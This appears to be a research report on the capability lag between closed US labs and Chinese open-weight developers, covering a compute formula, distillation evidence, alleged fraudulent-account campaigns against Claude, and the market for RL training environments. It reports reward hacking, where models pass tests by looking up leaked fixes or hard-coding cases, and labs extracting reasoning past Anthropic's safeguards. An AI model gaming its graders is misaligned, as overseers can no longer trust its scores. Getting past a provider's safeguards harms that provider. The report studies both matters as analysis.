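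Interconnects called it surprising that closed models did not pull further ahead from mid-2025, given how much more compute their developers had. Ho suggests that the capability gap stayed about the same because the compute gap did. Ho's explanation fits the formula, in which a constant *K* gives a constant lag, but it doesn't explain why the lag is so short.

Savings from copying could explain a lag as short as four months. With *g* = 4 and *e* = 3.5, such a lag implies that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute cut its compute needs by a factor of about four. This is close to the several-fold saving that Ho considers plausible from training on a stronger model's outputs. Interconnects likewise argues that catching up costs less than inventing the next method, but attributes K3's success mainly to Moonshot's own engineering.

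The gap in training compute may also be smaller than the gap in total spending. Chinese labs have had fewer customers to serve, so Interconnects suggests that they can use a larger share of their compute for training. Company accounts support this, but the effect is modest. Scaled to a full year, Anthropic's total compute spending was about 11 times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined, while its R&D compute spending was about 7 times theirs. The Chinese labs' advantage may be shrinking, since demand for Moonshot's K3 was so high that the company had to pause new subscriptions.

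A tenfold gap may not apply to the best followers. Epoch AI's comparison of accounts does not include Moonshot or DeepSeek. If Moonshot has several times as much compute as MiniMax, its short lag is easier to explain.

The leaders' choices probably helped followers as well. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis showing that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. As long as progress came mainly from new training methods, followers did not have to match ever larger pretraining runs. That advantage would disappear if the leaders returned to scaling up their base models, and according to the same analysis, OpenAI was likely to do so with GPT-6.

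The available evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the formula divides the budget gap *K* by the saving *D*. A tenfold gap with a fourfold saving therefore gives the same lag as a 2.5-fold gap with no saving. The formula shows that a tenfold budget gap is compatible with a lag of a few months, even if the followers are no better at research.

### What the model leaves out

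The model sets no minimum time for a training run, so it gives a lag of zero when *K* equals *D*, although even a follower with plenty of compute would need time for training. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, because waiting for better chips and methods would then make more economic sense than training for longer. A follower that had to start such a run after seeing the leader's result could not catch up within a few months.

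Followers avoid part of this delay by working in parallel. DeepSeek, for example, was already building R1's base model when OpenAI announced o1. The minimum time to reproduce a result is therefore short when the result comes from post-training and much longer when it depends on a new base model.

The formula also leaves out data and skill. Extra chips don't supply realistic practice tasks, customer feedback or experienced engineers. If RL environments for long software projects are the scarce resource, even a company with as much compute as Anthropic could take a long time to catch up. Differences in skill can also help a follower. Mertens and colleagues found that some models used compute 41 times as efficiently as others from the same developer, even after allowing for their release dates.

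The formula also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for everyone. If the largest gains come only at the largest scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, *e* will be lower for followers than for leaders, and the lag will be longer.

### If the gap widens

Suppose the leaders' compute keeps growing fourfold a year while their followers' grows only 2.5-fold. The compute gap would then widen by a factor of 1.6 each year, from tenfold to about 26-fold after two years. If efficiency also improved 3.5-fold a year, the followers' lag would increase by two to three months a year. That would add up over time, but the lag would grow much more slowly than the compute gap.

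Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese labs is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. He is less sure about the longer term and notes that the leaders could pull further ahead by using their best models to speed up their research.

The leaders, however, may not be able to sustain their current growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the industry only until they use most of its compute. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their combined share would pass 80% in about five years. After that, growing fourfold a year would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Slower growth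 by the leaders would help followers only if the followers could still expand their own compute, which for Chinese laboratories depends on memory production and export rules as much as on money.

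## Evidence on distillation and hidden reasoning traces

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can stay about four months behind if copying reduces the compute it needs roughly fourfold. Training on a stronger model's outputs is the kind of copying most likely to save that much, and it works best when the follower can see that model's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from the start, and developers of closed models now typically hide theirs too.

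### Two meanings of distillation

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the word distillation to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which a student model learns to match all of a teacher model's probabilities. Most people now use the word more loosely, to mean training the student on text that the teacher wrote.

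Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 60% chance of being "so", 30% of being "therefore" and 10% of being "hence". The strict method trains the student to minimise

loss = −[0.6 log *p*(so) + 0.3 log *p*(therefore) + 0.1 log *p*(hence)],

where *p* is the student's own probability for each word. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Under the looser method, the teacher picks one word, say "so", and the loss is just −log *p*(so). The student would need many more samples to learn how the teacher ranked the alternatives.

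Strict distillation requires the teacher model's output probabilities. A developer has these for its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model usually get only text. The accusations against Chinese developers are therefore about the looser method of training on the teacher's text, which Interconnects prefers to call synthetic data.

The datasets for this method have grown much larger. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, Stanford's Alpaca dataset (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3 (2025) has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average example therefore grew from about 190 tokens to about 8,300, presumably because the later examples include long reasoning traces.

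In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the models copied its style convincingly but improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. Since then, base models have become much stronger, and the examples show how to reach an answer as well as the answer. Developers also filter the examples more carefully, as in Light-R1. Models still copy style, though. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand point out that a model learns its style of response during fine-tuning, which is why some models introduce themselves as Claude.

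### R1's reasoning in smaller models

In the best-known distillation experiment, DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without any RL. Epoch AI lists the results on the AIME, MATH (an easier set of mathematics problems), and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
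| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student came close to R1 in mathematics but scored 9 points lower in science, which requires more factual knowledge. Smaller students scored lower in every area, and their scores fell fastest on the hardest mathematics. Anson Ho of Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

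At 32 billion parameters, distillation worked better than RL. The best RL result from the Qwen base model was 60.4 on the AIME, while the distilled model scored 72.6. The two methods also work well together, since Skywork matched R1 on the AIME by applying RL to the distilled model.

Distillation was very cheap once the teacher existed. Ho puts the material needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through it with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about

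6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations,

which is roughly a five-thousandth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for R1. But this leaves out the base model, which Alibaba had already trained at great expense.

Students can also learn from much less material. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Muennighoff and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues, in which compact models acquired strong reasoning this way. Some researchers have needed only about 1,000 examples. So few examples probably teach the student to use what it learned in pretraining rather than much new mathematics, which would also explain why the same 800,000 examples helped the 32-billion-parameter model much more than the smallest one. Students also copy the teacher's flaws, including its long and unnecessary reasoning.

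### Full traces, summaries and answers

A developer that hides a reasoning trace usually shows customers a short summary and the final answer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) compares the lengths of the summaries and hidden traces for GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI. The median summary was about 592 tokens, and the hidden traces were typically about 4.2 times as long.

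In one of the study's examples, the problem is to find the number that makes two vectors parallel. The summary outlines a plan to work out each vector, set up a proportion and solve it, and the answer gives a few lines of algebra. A full trace would normally also contain checks, revisions and abandoned attempts. R1's traces for the study's questions averaged about 6,100 tokens.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested how useful the hidden reasoning traces are for distillation. They trained two small models on different data and evaluated them on competition mathematics (MATH500) and on science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam (JEEBench). They also tried substitute traces that another model had written to accompany the teacher model's answers.

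| Student | Training material | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No further training | MATH500 | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | R1's answers only | MATH500 | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | MATH500 | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.4 mini's answers with substitute traces | MATH500 | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A weak reasoning model's own traces | JEEBench | 19.7% |
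| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5.4 mini's answers with substitute traces | JEEBench | 31.6% |

Training Qwen on answers alone made it worse. Alibaba seems to have already optimised this model for MATH500, and training it to give short answers probably disrupted its effective step-by-step problem solving. Training on summaries also worked poorly. Hiding traces therefore does defeat the simplest form of distillation, in which a follower trains on whatever the service displays.

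The results for substitute traces are less comforting for developers of closed models. The substitutes more than tripled Llama's score, and some taught students better than R1's real traces did, perhaps because they contained fewer dead ends. A student can therefore learn from a useful trace that isn't the teacher's own. *TraceForge* (2026) notes that the method did less well on programming, where the style and format of the substitutes didn't fit. It also points out that a model's written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

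These experiments used 10,000 questions, most with short answers, and student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They provide little evidence on whether a model with a trillion parameters could learn to do long software projects this way.

There is less evidence on outputs that developers deliberately make harder to learn from. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) announced work on such safeguards in February. In September, the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts "less useful for training another model". Anthropic gave no figure for the effect. The low score for training on summaries suggests the effect could be large for a follower that trains on them directly, and much smaller for one that can replace the missing reasoning.

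### What Anthropic and the US government allege

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's reply. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic published new counts and also named Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

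| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |

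Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as Kimi's, and kept at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Ho estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens each. At that length, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February come to about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1. That could have helped DeepSeek train a particular skill, but hardly a whole model. DeepSeek's July exchanges would come to about 93 billion tokens, and Alibaba's to more than a trillion. If Anthropic's counts are right, the number of tokens was no longer a constraint by then.

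Distillers can also start collecting outputs from a new frontier model almost as soon as it comes out, though training on them takes longer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

All these counts come from Anthropic's own records, and outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details of the requests and similar clues. In some cases, unnamed industry partners saw the same activity on their own services. Anthropic competes with every company it named, and it uses the accusations to argue for controls on chip exports. But Lawfare reports that Google and OpenAI made similar complaints in February.

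The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

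Release dates limit what the alleged distillation could have achieved. According to the advisory, for example, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot presented K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's outputs in a late stage of fine-tuning, but they can't have contributed much to K3's pretraining.

The best evidence from outside the dispute comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and built 10,750 bilingual examples, then used these to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described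 using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

These documents show that the practice is common and that Chinese researchers often describe it openly. But most of the published projects concern smaller or specialised models, so they don't show how much Moonshot's or DeepSeek's flagship models benefited from American ones.

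### How China has replied

The day after the advisory, China's foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators had called distillation a standard development technique. A US official told Reuters that the regulators were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

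DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory. Alibaba also did not immediately comment on the count of 151 million exchanges, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Others have defended them. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He said that the whole industry uses distillation and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The first point is true, since American laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. But it doesn't answer Anthropic's charges of fraudulent accounts and breaches of its terms.

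### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

The advisory accuses DeepSeek of distilling American models to train R1 and V3, and calls the well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. If R1 depended on o1's outputs, how soon it followed o1 would be a poor guide to how fast others could rebuild a frontier result independently.

The NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Several came out too late to have contributed to the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, and could only have helped with later versions. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out before R1, so DeepSeek could have used them. The list does not include o1.

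DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training data included answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers can't have included o1's reasoning, because the data ended two months before OpenAI announced o1. R1-Zero then learned to reason through RL alone.

Both facts come from DeepSeek's own account. StepFun and ByteDance confirmed part of it by getting large gains from RL on a different base model. Text from GPT-4 or GPT-4o may also have made V3 a better starting point, which is harder to rule out. If so, OpenAI's older models contributed indirectly to R1, but the reasoning method itself did not require access to o1's traces.

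### How much does distillation contribute?

Ho estimates that distillation reduces compute several-fold, starting from the GPQA scores of models distilled from R1. Without distillation, reaching those scores would have taken several times as much pretraining compute. On MATH, the apparent saving was many times larger, which made him wary of relying on individual tests.

Broader comparisons suggested a more modest saving. Olmo 3 was trained on a sixth of the usual number of tokens, but distillation was only one part of the process that made this possible, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. He also looked at OpenAI's mini models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those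 that require a lot of factual knowledge.

The Olmo figure measures tokens, the mini models differ in parameters, and neither converts directly into compute. Ho calls the evidence patchy, and his several-fold estimate is best treated as an informed guess.

Lambert and Brand think distillation matters less than most commentators assume and is becoming less important. They agree that Chinese developers use outputs from Claude and GPT in early fine-tuning, where a few good examples can get a model started in a new area. But developers now put more of their effort into large-scale RL, where a teacher model's worked solutions are much less useful.

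The technology writer Ben Thompson, by contrast, suggests that distillation becomes more valuable as RL grows, because a strong model can grade the student model's attempts during RL. Lambert and Brand reply that a big run involves millions of attempts, perhaps 20 to 40 million in one recent case, so grading them all with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 would be very expensive and slow training. They add that a smaller grader built for the purpose might work as well.

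Anthropic's reports partly support Thompson. They describe DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers for RL, Zhipu using it to judge outputs and write tasks, and Alibaba using it to help build RL environments. This kind of help doesn't require a strong model to grade every attempt, since a few thousand well-designed tasks could improve a whole RL run. Counting only the copied answers would miss that effect. Anthropic also says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it hasn't given numbers.

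Free access to a strong teacher model has not been enough for American developers to catch up with Moonshot. Anyone can download Moonshot's models and generate as much training material as they like, including reasoning traces. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model. Lambert and Brand describe Inkling's scores as decent but not at the frontier. Even Amazon's Ergo came out about six months behind the closed frontier.

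Researchers don't fully understand what makes a good teacher model. According to Lambert and Brand, the best public dataset for reasoning still relies on outputs from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and many attempts to replace them with outputs from a much stronger model have brought no improvement. Lambert and Brand aren't sure that unlimited access to Claude's reasoning traces would make Olmo smarter.

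A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second account fits the experiments better. R1-Zero's results and Moonshot's efficient training are hard to explain by copying alone, and American developers with access to open teacher models haven't matched Moonshot. Still, a three- or fourfold saving from distillation would be a large contribution.

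### Does hiding traces slow followers?

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, and DeepSeek matched o1-preview 130 days later. This shows that a follower can catch up without seeing the leader's reasoning if it has a strong base model and problems whose answers a program can check. Hiding the traces may still have slowed other developers. If OpenAI had published them, DeepSeek might have skipped some experiments, and less capable developers could have started sooner. After DeepSeek released R1 with visible traces, several small teams produced competent reasoning models within about three months.

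The effect is probably largest for developers that lack the compute or skill to run RL themselves. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that losing distillation would be only a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent Chinese labs more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. This matters for the open-weight lag because Moonshot, which has often led open-weight development, is one of the independent labs.

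The compute formula gives a rough sense of scale. Suppose a follower's compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold. If hidden traces halve the saving from copying, the lag grows by

ln 2 / (ln 4 + ln 3) ≈ 0.28 years,

or just over three months. Losing a fourfold saving completely would add nearly seven months. Hiding traces is unlikely to have that much effect, because followers can still learn from answers, write substitute reasoning or use other teachers.

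Open-weight models are the most important of those other teachers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see its reasoning traces. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to rely on these models more, which reduces the need for outputs from Claude or GPT. Since the best open-weight model is now about three months behind closed models on a broad index, hiding a closed model's reasoning mainly protects what closed developers have learned in those months.

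Agents make traces harder to protect in another way. When a customer uses Claude to repair a program, the customer's own software usually runs the commands and receives the edited code, so the developer can hide the model's reasoning but not its actions. A record of successful actions is useful for training models on long tasks, although Lambert and Brand consider it much more useful with the reasoning included.

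Hiding reasoning traces may not keep them from competitors either. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories extracted some of Claude's reasoning despite its safeguards, which it says it has since strengthened. Stronger safeguards on one model can also lead distillers to use another. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distill cybersecurity skills from Fable 5, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

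Withholding a model prevents other developers from distilling it. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, which it never offered to the general public. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. This suggests that withholding one model delays competitors by months at most when they can still buy access to models nearly as good. Zhipu could still learn from other American models, so the case doesn't show how long it would have taken without them.

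## Evidence on training environments and agentic data

A follower can train its model on Claude's transcripts, but to get beyond those examples, the model has to learn by trial and error. That requires tasks, simulated software and a reliable way to score attempts. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of its progress came from post-training. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but no comparable stock of tasks exists for this kind of training. Developers have to build or buy the tasks, and they keep most of them private.

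### Why agents need more than mathematics problems

To practise mathematics, a model needs only a question and a known answer, but an agent also needs an environment to act in. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI, describe several. One might be a copy of Airbnb's website, where the model clicks and types to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Another might be a copy of Excel, where the model builds a table of revenue by region and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. A copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one.

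Long tasks are harder to learn from because successes are rare. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will complete a 10-step task 60% of the time, a 50-step task 8% of the time and a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. R1's training method learns nothing when every attempt fails, so the developer has to make enough attempts to see at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

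1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 28% with the 16 attempts that DeepSeek used for R1, 73% with 64 attempts and 92% with 128. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that they wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Agents' attempts are also slow, because the software has to run at every step. A developer with little compute is therefore at a disadvantage even if it has the same tasks as the leader.

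The scorer also has to be hard to fool. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. A model might look up the solution online, or find it in the project's version history if the builder forgot to remove later changes. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports leaks of this kind in the logs of two thirds of the environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi published for its MiMo v2.6 model.

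Even well-known tests have faulty tasks. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and 59.4% of 138 sampled problems from the test had serious faults. Faulty tasks teach models bad habits and waste compute. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL.

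### How a bug becomes a training task

Kourabi and Patel describe the method used to build SWE-rebench, a large public collection of programming tasks, and expect that leading developers do something similar. The method starts with pull requests, which are changes that programmers have proposed to a project.

1. The builders collected 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept those that the project had accepted, that described the problem well, that affected more than one file, and that added or changed tests.
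2. A language model read each project's installation files and wrote a recipe for setting it up, including the version of Python and the command that runs the tests.
3. A program set the project up in a container, an isolated software environment, and ran the tests before and after the human programmer's fix. It kept the task only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and no other test broke.
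4. In training, the model receives the faulty code and a description of the problem, without the fix. It reads files, edits them and runs commands until it submits a solution.
5. The grader runs the tests again. The model earns the reward if the failing tests now pass and the others still do.
6. The developer repeats this over many attempts and adjusts the model towards the successful ones.

Suppose a calendar program wrongly rejects 29 February. A proper fix adds the leap-year rule. But if the tests check only 2024 and 2028, a model could get the same reward by adding exceptions for those two years. The environment's builder has to anticipate such shortcuts, usually over many rounds of checking.

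SWE-rebench produced 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the pull requests it started with. SWE-smith gets more tasks from each codebase by deliberately creating bugs. It uses a model to introduce subtle errors, makes mechanical changes such as removing a loop, undoes old fixes, and combines several small bugs into a harder one. Any bug that breaks an existing test can become a task. Private code is also valuable for making tasks, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups just to get their code.

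### The private market

Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows exactly what they spend on environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, a broader category. Both amounts are small compared with the $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on R&D compute in 2026.

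More than 35 companies had started selling environments by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel. Most had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that Halluminate sells simulated finance work to four top American laboratories and earns tens of millions of dollars a year. Investors are still funding newcomers. Plato, which simulates whole jobs, raised $16 million in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn*). *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among that vendor's backers.

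Older data companies sell environments too. They can recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers quickly to write tasks and grading criteria. Mercor, one of the largest, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, and 91% of it came from developers of foundation models. These figures come from fundraising documents cited in *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) and cover all of Mercor's data work.

The known prices come from interviews and press reports, and they vary widely with quality.

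| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | Usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain |
| Record of one user's actions, in China | 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $140–430) | Huxiu |
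| Record of a complete piece of work, in China | About 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) | Huxiu |

If Anthropic spent $1 billion on tasks at $2,000 each, it could buy 500,000 of them. Exclusive rights would reduce that to between 100,000 and 125,000. The premium for exclusivity suggests that vendors expect to sell an ordinary environment to several customers, which makes it expensive to keep environments from rivals.

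Some environments are never sold. Barber and Denain report that laboratories are building more of their own, partly to avoid vendors' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret. Software companies also make good partners because they know their own products' quirks. Anthropic works with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Followers would find it harder to copy environments built through such partnerships than to buy a copy of a website.

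### What followers have built and bought

DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. That is slightly more than SWE-rebench contains, and about a twentieth of the number $1 billion would buy at $2,000 each. By then, Moonshot had built infrastructure that could run more than 10,000 environments at once.

Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro, which it trained with RL on hundreds of kinds of task together. Its Kimi launch post describes improvements to the RL software, the isolated systems where the model attempts tasks, and the scheduling of those attempts, along with a shared platform for checking environment quality. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, K3.1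 Pro scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3.

K3 and K3.1 Pro share a base model, so the improvement on long tasks came from post-training. Maier notes that Moonshot gave no figures for training data or compute, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from new environments. He also notes that Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro at maximum effort, mostly inside Anthropic's Claude Code, and took some competitors' scores from other sources. The narrow gap to Opus 5.5 may therefore not hold under equal conditions.

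Accounts differ on how much outside data Chinese developers buy. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese laboratories in April 2026, how little the researchers seemed to use surprised them. By July they were hearing of new Chinese data companies and of laboratories that wanted to buy, and Brand was wary of taking the earlier statements at face value. Kourabi and Patel had already written in January that they believed the American company Surge was selling to Moonshot and Zhipu. They thought Surge's environments had played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

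Later reports support the view that Chinese laboratories buy American data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises investigations by Forbes and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Forbes reported that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The estimate came from two entrepreneurs, who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers all labelling, and nobody has published a separate figure for environments. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold programming environments to Alibaba.

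Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's core spending on high-end data much lower, at 1–2 billion yuan (roughly $150–300 million). If both estimates are right, much of the $500 million must go to simpler data. By either estimate, China's laboratories together spend less than the $1 billion Anthropic was considering spending on environments alone.

Quality is another problem for followers. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price was 1.5–3 yuan per item. The supplier labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Buyers now train models with and without each supplier's data, and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. CMLKevin and Sun add that Chinese laboratories assign few people to checking environments, because project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities and are unwilling to slow development.

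### Environments anyone can use

The American company Prime Intellect launched its Environments Hub, a public collection of reinforcement learning environments, on 27 August 2025. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes each environment as a package of the task, the harness and the grading criteria. Prime Intellect has offered bounties for new environments, including tasks based on textbook questions and a race to train a small language model. Developers can also use the environments to test models, and Cloutier and colleagues ran most of their comparisons of open and closed models with tools from the Hub.

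Training is still expensive when environments are free. According to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025), a meaningful RL run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Large runs also need well-tested settings and specialised software.

EconoTimes reports that the company Mercor used only 1,928 tasks to further train Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At $200–2,000 each, the training tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. If Mechanize's estimate applies to a run of this kind, compute would have cost another $4.6 million.

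Mercor sells such tasks, so it had an interest in a good result. The improved model also still failed nearly three quarters of the time. But if the cost figures are about right, a developer with an open base model could substantially improve it in a chosen area for less than $10 million. Lambert expects people could train Kimi K3 this way to match Opus and GPT in many niche areas. Kimi K3's size is an obstacle, since just loading the model takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips.

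### Learning from customers

Simulated tasks partly substitute for watching people use a model. Programmers using Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex may accept the model's changes, correct them or give up. An AI company that collects these reactions can use them as rewards to keep updating the model while people use it, which researchers call online RL.

Lambert argues in Interconnects that training on user feedback is the first clear technical area where closed laboratories could dominate open-weight models. Closed laboratories' customers constantly bring new problems, including ones that no vendor would have thought to simulate. A follower cannot simply buy the same feedback, because users' reactions to Claude's mistakes are less useful for correcting Kimi's. Kourabi and Patel believe that user data lets the coding products Cursor and Windsurf train competitive models without a leading laboratory's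 resources. This supports Lambert's argument, but it also means that a popular product can partly make up for a small budget.

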